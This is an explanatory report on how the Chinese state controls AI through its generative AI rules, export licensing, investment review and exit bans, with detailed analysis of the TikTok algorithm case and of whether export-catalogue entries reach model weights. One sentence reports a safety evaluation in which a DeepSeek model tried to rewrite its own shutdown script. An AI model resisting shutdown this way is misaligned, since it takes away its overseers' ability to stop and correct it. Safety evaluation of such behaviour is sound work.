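# Chinese state controls on AI technology, model weights and researchers beyond the generative AI rules

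## What the generative AI rules leave to other state powers

China's best-known AI rules govern services offered to the public, such as chatbots and image generators. The Chinese state also has powers that apply whether or not a company offers such a service. It can require a licence before a technology leaves the country, block or undo a foreign purchase of a Chinese company, restrict a company's investment abroad, and stop a named person at the border. Officials can also simply tell a company what they want. Most of these powers predate ChatGPT, but they bear directly on frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that train models near the highest capability of the time. The assets of such a developer that a state might want to keep are mostly files and the people who know how to make them, rather than public services.

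### The scope of the generative AI measures

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A provider is responsible for what its service generates and must act on illegal content it finds. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. The measures therefore don't cover a laboratory training a model of any size, a bank running one for its own staff, or a Chinese company selling a service only to customers abroad. Merely publishing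 a model can also fall outside the measures, because they don't mention it.

Under the generative AI rules, a provider that discovers abuse must warn the user, limit functions or end the service. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, order it to suspend the service. No article provides for stopping a training run, withholding a model file or rejecting a buyer. On ownership, Article 23 requires only that foreign investment in generative AI services comply with foreign investment laws.

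The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led the seven bodies that signed the measures. Three other signatories also hold powers of a different kind: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the state planning body), the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the Ministry of Public Security. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs export licensing, did not sign.

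### Weights, open-weight release and API access

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output for a given input. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run and alter the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes that file for anyone to download. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford survey of Chinese developers, distinguishes this from open source in the strict sense, which would include the training data and code and which few developers offer. A closed model stays on machines that the developer controls. Customers use it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive answers without giving them the weights.

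When a developer offers a model through an API, every request passes through its systems. It can filter requests, suspend a customer or withdraw the model from everyone at once, and a government with authority over the developer can order it to do any of these things. The developer loses this control over a downloaded copy, which runs on someone else's hardware, needs no further contact with the company, and survives if the company deletes the original page. People also modify their copies and publish the results. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that by March 2026 Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, hosted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) notes that neither the developer nor the regulator can see where such files have gone.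 An order to stop distribution can block the release of the next model, but it does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

Downloading a model's weights also leaves some safeguards behind, because a hosted service's filters run on the provider's servers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports an outside evaluation by the safety organisation Concordia AI, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40% without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. The result covers one behaviour in one model, so the size of the gap may not hold for others.

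Not everyone who obtains a model's weights can make full use of them. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A senior engineer at the developer Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that few people have the computing power to harm China with a published model, and that the one actor that does, the United States, already has stronger models. The engineer's company gains from open release, and the argument barely covers small models or criminals who can rent hardware. Still, it helps explain why officials might tolerate open release even though they cannot reverse it.

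Article 22 of the generative AI measures counts access through programmable interfaces as a service and adds "other means", which a regulator could stretch to cover uploading model weights for download. The plainer reading is that the provider is whoever runs the model for the public, since someone who only uploads weights generates no content for anyone. A Chinese court has drawn a comparable line in an infringement case. According to Just Security's account, modifying and commercialising an open model can turn a more or less neutral technology supplier into a contributor to the infringement.

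The internet regulator can still put pressure on a company that publishes model weights if the company also runs a public service, even if the weights themselves are outside the rules. DeepSeek, for example, has a website and an API, and the measures cover what those offer to the mainland public. Export law may take the opposite approach. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft export catalogue of October 2026 would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exclude API access.

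### The main developers

Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish powerful models. Six of the most prominent companies follow noticeably different policies, and some have changed theirs more than once.

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou start-up that released the R1 reasoning model in January 2025, published a risk policy on 3 December 2026 that requires separate approvals for hosted services and open-weight releases. According to ChinaTechNews, the company will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that trails the best open-weight model in a given area follows the ordinary release process. One that matches or beats it needs further risk analysis, mitigation, tests with the external guardrails removed,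 and the consent of the company's ethics committee. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek will publish the weights only with a documented safety margin. The company relies on expert judgement for these decisions and sets no fixed numerical limits.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, has changed course repeatedly on whether to publish the weights of its largest models. According to Webster, it offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, then resumed publishing the weights of its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8. On 16 November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max with closed weights, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). It released a smaller model of the same generation with open weights in early December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token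 context* (2026).

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed, but Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, uploaded the full weights of its flagship Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, a day ahead of schedule. Moonshot also asks outside companies that host its models for a share of their revenue, a practice that Alibaba has copied. Such a term gives the developer a claim against businesses it can find, but no way to switch off a copy of the model.

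Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a spin-off of Tsinghua University and published its GLM 5.2 model openly in 2026. Its flagship model was closed in 2024, but its leaders changed their minds about openness because of R1. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in an interview that Cheung and Wang cite that a Chinese company has to publish its models openly to enter the American market, because customers there will not accept its API. MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong, now releases its models in stages. It launched its M4 model in December 2026 through its coding product and its API, and plans to publish the weights after internal and third-party safety evaluations that it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

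### Which authority controls what

A foreign company that wants what one of these developers has could license the technology, obtain the weights, buy the developer, deal with the developer after it relocates to another country, or hire its engineers one at a time. Chinese law has an instrument for controlling each of these routes, and different officials run them.

| What the state controls | Instrument | Authority |
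|---|---|---|
| The technology | Export catalogue: a licence for restricted technology, a ban on exporting prohibited technology | MOFCOM, with the Ministry of Science and Technology |
| The company's ownership | Foreign investment security review | A review office inside the NDRC, which the NDRC leads jointly with MOFCOM |
| The company's move abroad | Rules on outbound investment | NDRC and MOFCOM |
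| The person | Exit ban | Police, state security bodies, courts and other competent bodies; border officers of the National Immigration Administration enforce it |

Each control covers only some of the ways AI capability can leave China. Export licences apply to technology, so a sale of shares may not require one if no files cross the border. The investment review examines who will own or control a business in China, so it cannot stop an engineer from resigning and taking a job in California. An exit ban can keep the engineer in the country, but it does not stop model weights from being sent abroad. Several authorities can therefore become involved in the same transaction, and a problem under one control can lead officials to tighten another. For example, after China blocked Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus in April 2026, the next large step was an export measure. Brand and Lambert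 (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, relay the view that this measure may have been aimed more at sales like that one than at frontier models.

MOFCOM appears in three of the four rows, so it has considerable influence over any company that expects to need its approval. It can use some of that influence without putting anything in writing.

### Formal and informal control

Formal control rests on a published rule, a written decision or a stated procedure. A company can check whether the export catalogue lists its technology, apply for a licence and receive an answer. Outsiders can check at least part of this because there is a dated text that names an authority. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), for instance, identifies MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology as the joint issuers of the October draft. Informal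 control is official direction without a published rule or written decision. It may be advice, a meeting, or a request that staff hand in their passports.

Formal powers and informal requests are less separate in practice than the definitions suggest. A request from a ministry carries weight because the same ministry grants licences. Officials can also use a formal power with little notice, as when a traveller learns of an exit ban only at the airport. Webster assumes this overlap when he writes that the government can stop companies from releasing weights "whether through legal or other means". Because DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 were all released openly, he infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in them. He is probably right about models this conspicuous, but the inference assumes that someone in government examined each one in time to object, which the lack of intervention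 does not show.

Evidence of informal control is inherently scarcer, and much of what is public comes from journalists quoting unnamed sources. Such a story deserves more weight when a second newsroom confirms it from its own sources, when the company or ministry acknowledges it, or when the company then does something it had no evident commercial reason to do. Repeating the story does not add evidence. Cheung and Wang state as fact that MOFCOM called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, but they cite only a Reuters story of 7 July 2026, so the two accounts are one piece of evidence. A denial, or silence from a ministry that seldom comments, is weak evidence either way.

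The timing of a company's decision to close a model's weights does not show whether Beijing ordered it. Alibaba closed the weights of Qwen4-Max a month after the export draft appeared, but it had already held back a top model earlier in the year. Webster thinks business reasons are the likeliest explanation for that earlier decision, since a company with a large cloud arm earns more when customers use its own servers. Even a well-sourced anonymous report usually supports only the conclusion that officials made a request of certain companies at a certain time. The wording of the request, its legal basis and the penalty for refusing are much harder to establish without a document or a named witness.

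## How the export catalogue works and what its 2020 AI entries say

The July 2025 version of the export catalogue has 23 prohibited items and 109 restricted ones, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University. The prohibited items include refining rare earths, making xuan calligraphy paper and editing human germ cells. The restricted ones range from cashmere goat breeding to drones. China added five AI technologies to the restricted part in August 2020, while ByteDance was negotiating the sale of TikTok's American business under orders from the US government.

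### The legal basis and the three classes of technology

The catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law, which China's legislature revised in December 2025 with effect from 1 March 2026. Article 16 lets companies export technology freely unless a law or regulation provides otherwise. Article 18 lists the grounds for restrictions, beginning with national security, the public interest and public morals. *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2025) compares the old and new versions and shows that the legislature added a twelfth ground to the original eleven, covering any other case in which a restriction is necessary.

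Under Article 20, MOFCOM draws up the catalogue with other departments. With the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, MOFCOM can also temporarily ban or restrict exports of a particular technology that is not in the catalogue, so exporters cannot assume that an unlisted technology will stay unrestricted.

The law prohibits the export of some technologies, restricts others by requiring a licence, and leaves the rest free to export. Exporters of free technologies still have to register the contract with the commerce authorities, who have three working days to complete the registration. The contract is valid even without it. Jing, Li and colleagues, lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons who explained the system in 2020, say exporters must register within 60 days of the contract taking effect. The old Foreign Trade Law had no fine for failing to register. The new one allows a fine of up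 to 50,000 yuan, but only if the exporter refuses to comply after a warning and an order to correct the failure.

### What counts as exporting a technology

Article 2 of the State Council's *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例* (2020), the Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export, defines an export as any transfer of technology from inside China to outside it through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. This includes assigning patents or patent applications, licensing patents, transferring technical secrets, providing technical services, and transferring technology by other means. A company can therefore export a technology through a licence or service contract, without selling it.

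The definition also covers transfers between a parent company and its subsidiary, as Ren, Huo and colleagues (2020) note in *China Amended its Technology Export Catalogue*. It applies whether the technology is the main object of a deal or incidental to it, and whether the party transferring it is Chinese or foreign. When MOFCOM revised the catalogue in 2020, it said that all transfers abroad had to follow the rules, "whether through trade, investment or other means", in the words of SHINE's *China adjusts catalogue of technologies subject to export bans, restrictions*.

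Han Kun Law Offices' *Brief Analysis of China's Technology Export Management System* describes a general assumption among businesses that the rules applied mainly to Chinese companies transferring technology to foreign ones. Read literally, the rules could cover anything developed in China, including the work of a foreign company's laboratory there. Han Kun's lawyers expected officials to clarify the point.

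Technology counts as exported under the Regulations only if it leaves the country through some economic dealing. Jing and colleagues conclude that showing a technology to a foreigner outside any such dealing is not an export.

### Applying for a licence

The Regulations give the licensing decision to MOFCOM, which has delegated it to provincial commerce departments since 2007. MOFCOM's 2009 measures on prohibited and restricted technology exports (*禁止出口限制出口技术管理办法*) set out the procedure. An exporter applies to the commerce department of the province where it is based, so ByteDance would apply to the Beijing Municipal Commerce Bureau and Hangzhou-based DeepSeek to the department in Zhejiang. If the technology is a state secret, the exporter must get clearance from the secrecy authorities before applying.

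The commerce department has 30 working days from receipt to decide, though it can ask for corrections or more material. Within the first five days it must send the file to the provincial science and technology department. That department convenes experts for a technical review and reports the result within 15 working days of the application.

The trade review examines whether the export fits China's foreign trade policy, industrial export policy and international commitments. The technical review covers national security first, then science and industrial policy, including whether the export would boost production of Chinese equipment and high-technology products. Officials could therefore judge a technology harmless and still reject the application on economic grounds. Apart from the national security question, neither review considers what a foreign user might do with the technology.

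If the application succeeds, the exporter receives a letter of intent, which is valid for three years. Nobody may hold substantive negotiations with the foreign side or make a legally binding commitment to export before the exporter receives this letter. Once the parties have signed a contract, the exporter submits the letter, a copy of the contract, a list of the technical documents it will send and proof of both parties' legal status. The department has 15 working days to check that the contract is genuine and decide on the licence. The contract takes effect only on the day the department issues the licence. An exporter that wants to change the technology it exports after that must go through the procedure again.

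The two official stages can take up to 45 working days, or about nine weeks, plus however long the parties need to negotiate. An exporter that disagrees with the outcome can ask for an administrative review or sue in a Chinese court.

This sequence suits a company licensing one technology to one customer, but it is awkward for mergers and investments, where the buyer and seller may not know which technologies will change hands until they have nearly finished negotiating. According to Han Kun, the parties to such deals commonly reach a final agreement first, then apply for a licence for the technology involved, and renegotiate the price or abandon the deal if they cannot get the licence. This practice seems to conflict with the ban on early negotiation, and the firm could not say how regulators would treat it.

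### Enforcement and penalties

Customs officers check licences, but Jing and colleagues note that customs law covers vehicles, goods and articles. Officers can therefore intercept a technology only when it travels in something physical, such as a chip or a disc. When a file is sent over a network, a bank is more likely than customs to check for a licence or registration certificate, because exporters use these documents to complete foreign exchange and banking formalities.

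A person who exports a prohibited technology, or a restricted one without a licence, can be prosecuted for smuggling, illegal business operations or leaking state secrets. Jing and colleagues put the maximum prison sentence for smuggling prohibited goods at 15 years. In less serious cases MOFCOM can issue a warning, confiscate the illegal gains, fine the exporter one to five times those gains, and revoke its permission to engage in foreign trade. The fine is one to three times the gains if the exporter has a licence but exceeds its scope. Jing and colleagues apply this lower range to restricted technologies in general, but Articles 43 and 44 of the Regulations apply the higher range to exports without a licence. Under the Foreign Trade Law, MOFCOM can also refuse an offender's licence applications for three years or bar it from the relevant trade for one to three years.

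A fine calculated as a multiple of gains is zero if the exporter earned nothing. The Foreign Trade Law allows a fine of up to 500,000 yuan when the gains are small or absent, but only where other laws and regulations contain no penalty, and the Regulations already contain one. For a company that gives a technology away, prosecution or the loss of trading rights is probably a more serious threat than a fine.

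### Dual-use control under a separate law

China controls technology with military uses under the Export Control Law, which the legislature passed on 17 October 2020 and which took effect on 1 December, according to China Justice Observer's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国出口管制法* (2020) defines dual-use items as goods, technologies and services that have both civil and military uses or that help raise military potential, particularly those useful for weapons of mass destruction. The catalogue has a broader purpose, since officials can list a technology to protect an industry or craft that has no military value.

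The Export Control Law covers more kinds of transfer than the catalogue. It applies when someone sends a controlled item out of China or when a Chinese citizen or organisation supplies one to a foreign organisation or individual, even if no trade, investment or technical cooperation is involved. An engineer in Shanghai who passes controlled technical data to a foreign colleague in the same office could fall under this law but not under the catalogue.

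The applications also differ. Under the *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), in China Daily's English text, an exporter of dual-use items applies to the state export control authorities, who decide alone or with other departments. According to Jing and colleagues, the exporter usually also has to submit a statement naming the end user and the end use. The 2009 measures require no such statement for a technology in the catalogue.

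When a technology falls under both regimes, the dual-use rules take priority under Article 80 of the Foreign Trade Law and Article 42 of the Regulations. Classifying technologies is difficult in practice. Jing and colleagues give the example of designs for third-generation nuclear power plants, which the 2020 catalogue restricts but which could also have military applications. AI with both civilian and military uses presents a similar problem. Because the 2020 AI entries are in the catalogue, the provincial procedure applies to them unless officials treat a particular export as dual-use.

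### The revision of 28 August 2020

MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology changed 53 items in the catalogue on 28 August 2020, in its first revision since 2008. They removed four prohibited items, including caffeine production and vitamin fermentation, and five restricted ones. They also amended 21 items and added 23 new restricted ones, including drones, lasers, 3D printing, cryptography and several kinds of defence against cyberattacks.

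Ren and colleagues count 33 prohibited and 117 restricted items before the revision, so there were 29 prohibited and 135 restricted items after it. MOFCOM said at the time that it planned to shorten the catalogue further, and the July 2025 totals show that it did.

The AI technologies are not among the 23 additions, although Jing and colleagues list two of them there. Each item in the catalogue has a general name followed by "control points", which specify the restricted technical content. CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology* shows that the ministries added five AI control points, numbered 17 to 21, to an existing item called "information processing technology". That item was already a collection of language tools, such as Chinese character recognition.

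### The five AI entries and their later wording

The entries reflect the commercial AI of the late 2010s. Speech synthesis turns text into a spoken voice. AI interactive interfaces let a person talk to a device, such as a smart speaker. Speech evaluation scores how well someone speaks, for example in a language test. The exam-marking entry covers software that reads and corrects written papers. Personalised recommendation uses data about each user to select what they see next. Some translators call this entry "personalised information push services".

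| Technology | What the 2020 entry listed | The wording in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech synthesis | Design, recording and labelling of text collections; analysis of speech signals and text; statistical modelling of speech | Only specialised technology for Chinese and ethnic minority languages |
| AI interactive interfaces | Speech recognition, microphone arrays, voice activation, interactive understanding | Only specialised technology for Chinese and ethnic minority languages |
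| Speech evaluation | Automatic scoring of reading aloud and of spoken expression; detection of pronunciation errors | No longer in the item |
| Exam marking | Recognition of printed and handwritten text in scans and photographs; correction of Chinese and English papers | Only specialised technology for Chinese and ethnic minority languages |
| Personalised recommendation | The name alone, with no examples | Still restricted in any language, now with a list of component technologies |

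None of the five entries had a numerical threshold in 2020, and the four that remain still have none. Other parts of the catalogue do set thresholds. They restrict software for supercomputers that perform at least 97 trillion operations per second, and translation from Chinese only if the system scores above 4.5 out of 5 on an assessment scale. Without such a limit, the same wording in 2020 covered both a simple recommendation tool for an online shop and the system behind TikTok. The law firm Steptoe observed that many of the new descriptions were generic, with undefined terms such as "key technologies", and that this could give officials some discretion in applying them.

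The December 2023 version narrowed the wording. CSET's July 2025 translation inserts that month's amendments into the December 2023 text. None of the amendments concerned AI, so the limits on language must already have been in the December 2023 version. On a plain reading, a company no longer needs a licence under these entries to export a speech synthesiser built only for English.

The entry for recommendation technology, by contrast, has no limit on language. The later version lists learning users' preferences, detecting those preferences in real time, modelling content, matching content to users, and the large-scale distributed computing that supports the algorithms, all based on continuous training with massive data. The list ends with "and so on", so it doesn't exclude other components, but it fits a large industrial system like ByteDance's much better than a shop's simple tool.

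The July 2025 revision dealt mainly with batteries and metals. Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) lists one new item, three removals and one modification. The ministries restricted technology for battery cathode materials, expanded an item on metals to cover more methods of extracting gallium and lithium, and dropped controls on building technologies. The AI entries in the revised catalogue do not mention model weights, so it is unclear whether the entries could cover them.

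### TikTok and the recommendation entry

When the ministries published the 2020 revision, ByteDance was discussing a sale of TikTok's US operations with several American companies. The US government had ordered the divestment after reviewing ByteDance's purchase of the app Musical.ly. One day after the revision, the state news agency Xinhua quoted Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, as saying that two of the new entries, AI interactive interfaces and personalised recommendation, might involve ByteDance's technology. He advised the company to consider whether it needed to suspend substantive negotiations and complete the application procedures first. The South China Morning Post reported that the Beijing Municipal Commerce Bureau had announced it would apply the new rule strictly.

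It is harder to tell whether officials wrote the recommendation entry with TikTok in mind. Han Kun's lawyers cautioned against reading too much into the revision, because the ministries had begun consulting on it in 2018. Most of its 53 changes have nothing to do with a video app. The long preparation explains why there was a revision, but it doesn't show when officials added this entry or why they published on that date. CSET's translator thought the Xinhua interview suggested that the leadership was moving towards blocking the sale, but that quoting an academic rather than an official left Beijing free to allow it.

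The entry gave Beijing a veto over the most valuable part of the deal, the recommendation algorithm. Recommendation technology was restricted rather than prohibited, so officials could approve a transfer, refuse it or wait for better terms. ByteDance could not lawfully begin substantive negotiations over the algorithm until it had a letter of intent. According to the South China Morning Post, prospective buyers discussed four ways to structure a purchase, including asking China to approve the sale of the algorithm and buying the US business without it. Steptoe cites media reports that Chinese officials had told ByteDance to submit any proposed transaction for approval. If the reports are right, the officials were asking for more than the catalogue required, since it covers transfers of technology and not sales of shares.

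No sale followed. Congress passed a law in 2024 to ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement while his administration negotiated.

Chinese and American officials reached an outline agreement on TikTok in Madrid in September 2025. CGTN's *China, U.S. reach basic framework consensus on resolving issues related to TikTok* (2025) quotes the two Chinese officials who briefed the press. Li Chenggang, a vice minister of commerce, said China would carry out technology export approvals according to its laws. Wang Jingtao, deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration, said the two sides had agreed on a licence to use the algorithm and other intellectual property. Three days later a MOFCOM spokesperson repeated that the government would review the export of technology and the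 authorisation of intellectual property (CGTN, 2025).

A licence let ByteDance share the algorithm while keeping ownership of it, but the export rules still applied, because licensing technology to a company abroad is also an export under Article 2. The Internet Governance Project (2025) reasoned that Wang's statement and the White House's executive order could both be satisfied only if China reviewed, and possibly authorised, ByteDance's export of the algorithm's intellectual property to a new American joint venture.

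The final deal, which closed on 22 January 2026, followed that outline. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX together own 45% of the joint venture, affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors own nearly a third, and ByteDance keeps almost 20%. The venture licenses the algorithm from ByteDance and will retrain it on data from American users. A month earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) had described an internal memo saying that the retraining was meant to keep the feed "free from outside manipulation" and that Oracle would audit compliance with the security terms. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) found that the announcement did not make fully clear who owns the algorithm, although a licence would normally leave ownership with ByteDance.

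How much the entry contributed to this outcome is uncertain. ByteDance had its own commercial reasons to keep the algorithm, and Trump's postponements removed much of the pressure to sell quickly. Still, the deal that closed did not include a full sale of the algorithm, which Beijing had been able to veto since 2020.

Axios' report on the closing does not mention a Chinese export licence. The 2009 measures require provinces to tell MOFCOM each January which licences they have granted, but not to publish them. Chinese officials had said publicly that the transfer needed their approval, so the closing suggests that they gave it, but does not show in what form or on what conditions. The process in Madrid was also very different from the written procedure, in which a provincial office approves an export before negotiations begin. National officials agreed the outline with a foreign government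 and left the approvals for later.

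## Whether the 2020 entries could reach model weights

The recommendation entry covers TikTok's algorithm, but it is much less clear whether any of the 2020 entries covers a language model's weights. An exporter needs a licence only if the weights count as technology, a catalogue entry covers that technology, and the weights leave China in a way that counts as an export. The question still matters after the draft of October 2026, because the 2020 entries remain in force until a revised catalogue takes effect. No court is known to have ruled on it, so lawyers have had to argue from the text.

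### Technology or product

The Regulations define the export of technology but not technology itself. They do list forms of transfer, and the one for technical secrets fits model weights much better than the one for patents. A patent is a right over an invention whose description is public, and sending someone a weights file assigns no patent. Closed weights are valuable information that the developer keeps confidential, and anyone who obtains a copy has the information that the secrecy protected. Publishing the weights ends the secrecy, but outsiders also obtain the secret through the upload.

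The catalogue treats source code, the closest familiar comparison to model weights, as technology. In CSET's translation, the restricted items include source code for recognising printed Chinese characters and for splitting text into segments, along with handwriting samples and collections of Chinese text. The prohibited items include China's models of the earth's gravity field. Like model weights, a gravity model is essentially a long table of coefficients fitted to measurements.

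A programmer can read and learn from code but not weights, a difference that could matter legally. Writing about American free-speech law, Rozenshtein (2024) argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights work mainly as instructions for machines, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. A Chinese law article, *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* (2026), similarly contrasts the fixed logic of code with matrices of parameters that encode probabilities, and finds that open-weight release differs from traditional open source in its legal character and licence terms.

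On this view, the technology is the training method, which consists of the model's architecture, data preparation and training code, and the weights are the product. Their owner can run the model without learning how to train another. MOFCOM's answers to reporters in October 2026 lend this view some support. According to the text in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the ministry said that products made with the newly listed technologies would be outside the controls.

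But a car buyer gets one car, while someone with a weights file can copy the model without limit, alter it and train it further. The catalogue makes a similar distinction for silkworms. It prohibits the export of their genetic resources but exempts first-generation hybrids, probably because hybrids do not breed true, so a foreign farmer can raise cocoons from them without acquiring the breed. Exporting weights is like exporting the breeding stock, whereas selling API access is like exporting the hybrids. The catalogue is also not limited to know-how, since it lists encryption hardware and certain map images.

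American officials faced the same problem in January 2025, when they created an export classification, 4E091, for the closed weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The letter E marks technology in the American system, which has separate letters for software and equipment. The officials withdrew the rule in May 2025, the same month a Chinese think tank's translation of it appeared on a MOFCOM website. The classification shows that weights can fit into an ordinary export control list as technology, though it has no force in China.

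Practising lawyers in China had reached a similar view before the October draft. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 企业出海（三）*, a Han Kun Law Offices guide for AI companies expanding abroad, warned in April that licensing or supplying a base model's weights to a foreign party could count as exporting technology. In their experience, regulators had begun to consider whether a technical capability moves abroad, not only whether something physical does. Under that approach, weights are technology because they contain most of what a model can do.

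This is probably the better reading for a large model whose developer keeps the weights secret, but it may not hold for every weights file. MOFCOM's October answers exclude lightweight deployment on users' own devices, which also gives foreign users the model's weights.

### Testing the entries against four kinds of model

Even if weights are technology, an exporter needs a licence only for technology that the catalogue lists. The entries for AI interactive interfaces and personalised recommendation have the widest potential reach. The table shows how they might apply to a chatbot, a speech model, a recommender and a base model (a general language model not yet trained to hold conversations).

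| Model | Interactive-interface entry | Recommendation entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Arguable under the 2020 wording, which included "interactive understanding"; since December 2023, only if specialised for Chinese or a minority language | Only if it also selects content for each user from a profile | Doubtful, and weaker since 2023 |
| Speech model | Speech recognition fell under the 2020 wording; the same language limit now applies | No | Covered if built specially for Chinese or a minority language, mainly by the separate speech entries |
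| Recommender | No | Yes | Covered |
| Base model | No | No | Not covered by either entry |

The 2020 entry on speech synthesis came closest to naming trained parameters, because it listed the statistical modelling of speech. The weights of a Mandarin synthesiser are therefore among the clearest examples of weights that the old catalogue could cover. Coverage of a speech model trained on fifty languages depends on whether "specialised" describes the whole model or only its Chinese component, and the catalogue does not specify which.

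The same difficulty applies to chatbots. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models handle Chinese very well, but their developers built them for general use and trained them on many languages. The broader 2020 wording would have been easier to apply, and it was still in force in 2023, when Chinese companies were already publishing chat models.

The open-ended list in the recommendation entry gives little basis for covering language model weights, because every component it names concerns a user's preferences. A language model predicts text from preceding text. An assistant that remembers its user's tastes may contain some restricted technology, but that would not make its base model a recommender.

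The Manus case shows how little else the catalogue offered. Manus makes an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks for its user. When Meta bought the company in December 2025, Cui Fan, the professor who had commented on TikTok in 2020, looked for Chinese rules that might apply. In Geopolitechs' translation, *Meta–Manus Deal May Have Violated China's Technology Export Controls*, he called several entries highly relevant to AI companies and gave the recommendation entry as his example, but he did not claim that it covered Manus's technology. MOFCOM opened an inquiry in January 2026, but *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that the foreign investment security review stopped the deal.

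The best textual argument for covering a base model comes from older control points in the same item as the AI entries. One restricts high-scoring systems for translating from Chinese, and another covers the core technology of Chinese text processing. A strong language model might well reach the required translation score. Read literally, these points would restrict most of the good models that Chinese laboratories have published. However, the score comes from a 2019 standard for machine translation systems, and translation is only one of a general model's abilities. This reading would also undo the narrowing of December 2023.

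Liu and colleagues point to two further entries, on networks and software for supercomputers. A single modern AI chip exceeds the catalogue's speed threshold at the low numerical precision used in training, so almost every training cluster does too. These entries could cover the methods for linking and programming the chips, but they do not cover models trained on those chips.

### Whether a free upload is an export

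Jing and colleagues read Article 2 of the Regulations as covering only transfers that are part of an economic dealing. On that reading, posting weights on Hugging Face purely as a gift to the public would fall outside the definition, because the developer has no buyer and negotiates with nobody. The licensing procedure is also designed for a contract with a foreign party, and for an upload that party would be everyone with an internet connection.

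On the other hand, companies seldom publish weights with nothing to gain. The terms attached to a model usually permit foreigners to use it, much as a technology licence would. Moonshot's revenue-sharing terms make the release of Kimi K3 look like trade with the companies that host it. Even without such terms, a free model can advertise the developer's API or cloud service. The Regulations don't define "economic and technical cooperation", one of the kinds of dealing they cover, and their list of transfers ends with technology transfer by other means.

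MOFCOM's later statements support this broader reading. In October 2026 it included open-sourcing among the technology exports that would qualify for an automatic licence. The draft would change the catalogue but not Article 2, and a ministry cannot use a catalogue to widen a definition in State Council regulations. MOFCOM therefore seems to believe that the existing definition already covers at least some open releases. Its general test, according to Xinhua, is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to abroad, with no mention of payment. Companies have to take this view seriously because MOFCOM runs export licensing, but it dates from six years after the 2020 entries, and a court might read Article 2 more narrowly.

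A paid licence is much simpler. If a foreign company pays for a copy of closed weights, the transfer is plainly an export, because there is a contract, a price and an identifiable recipient. Whether it needs an export licence then depends only on whether the catalogue covers the model. Liu and colleagues saw a similar risk in running a model on foreign servers when the foreign party receives its weights, algorithm modules or even "interface capability". Including interface capability proved too cautious, since the October draft excludes API access.

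Like a free upload, moving staff and code to a foreign affiliate may involve no payment, but the definition covers transfers within a corporate group. Liu and colleagues warn that relocating a whole research team could be an export if a foreign entity obtains, keeps using or controls the algorithms, training frameworks or technical documents the team developed in China. Cui applied similar reasoning to Manus, which had moved its headquarters to Singapore before the sale. In his view, the important question was which technology had left the Chinese companies or individuals, when and how, rather than what a Singaporean company later passed to an American one.

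The 2020 text is harder to apply to engineers who take only what they remember. According to the law firm Zhong Lun (2026), new rules on outbound investment now address this directly. Without a licence, investors may not move restricted technology abroad by posting technicians overseas, giving guidance across borders or training foreign staff.

The current definition also limits the Regulations to, at most, the first transfer of weights out of China. If a user in France downloads the file and sends it to Brazil, the Regulations do not cover the transfer to Brazil. Cui expected a revision that might add "deemed exports", such as giving technology to a foreigner inside China, and "re-exports", in which someone abroad passes it to a third country. The State Council had put the Regulations on its 2025 list for preparatory work.

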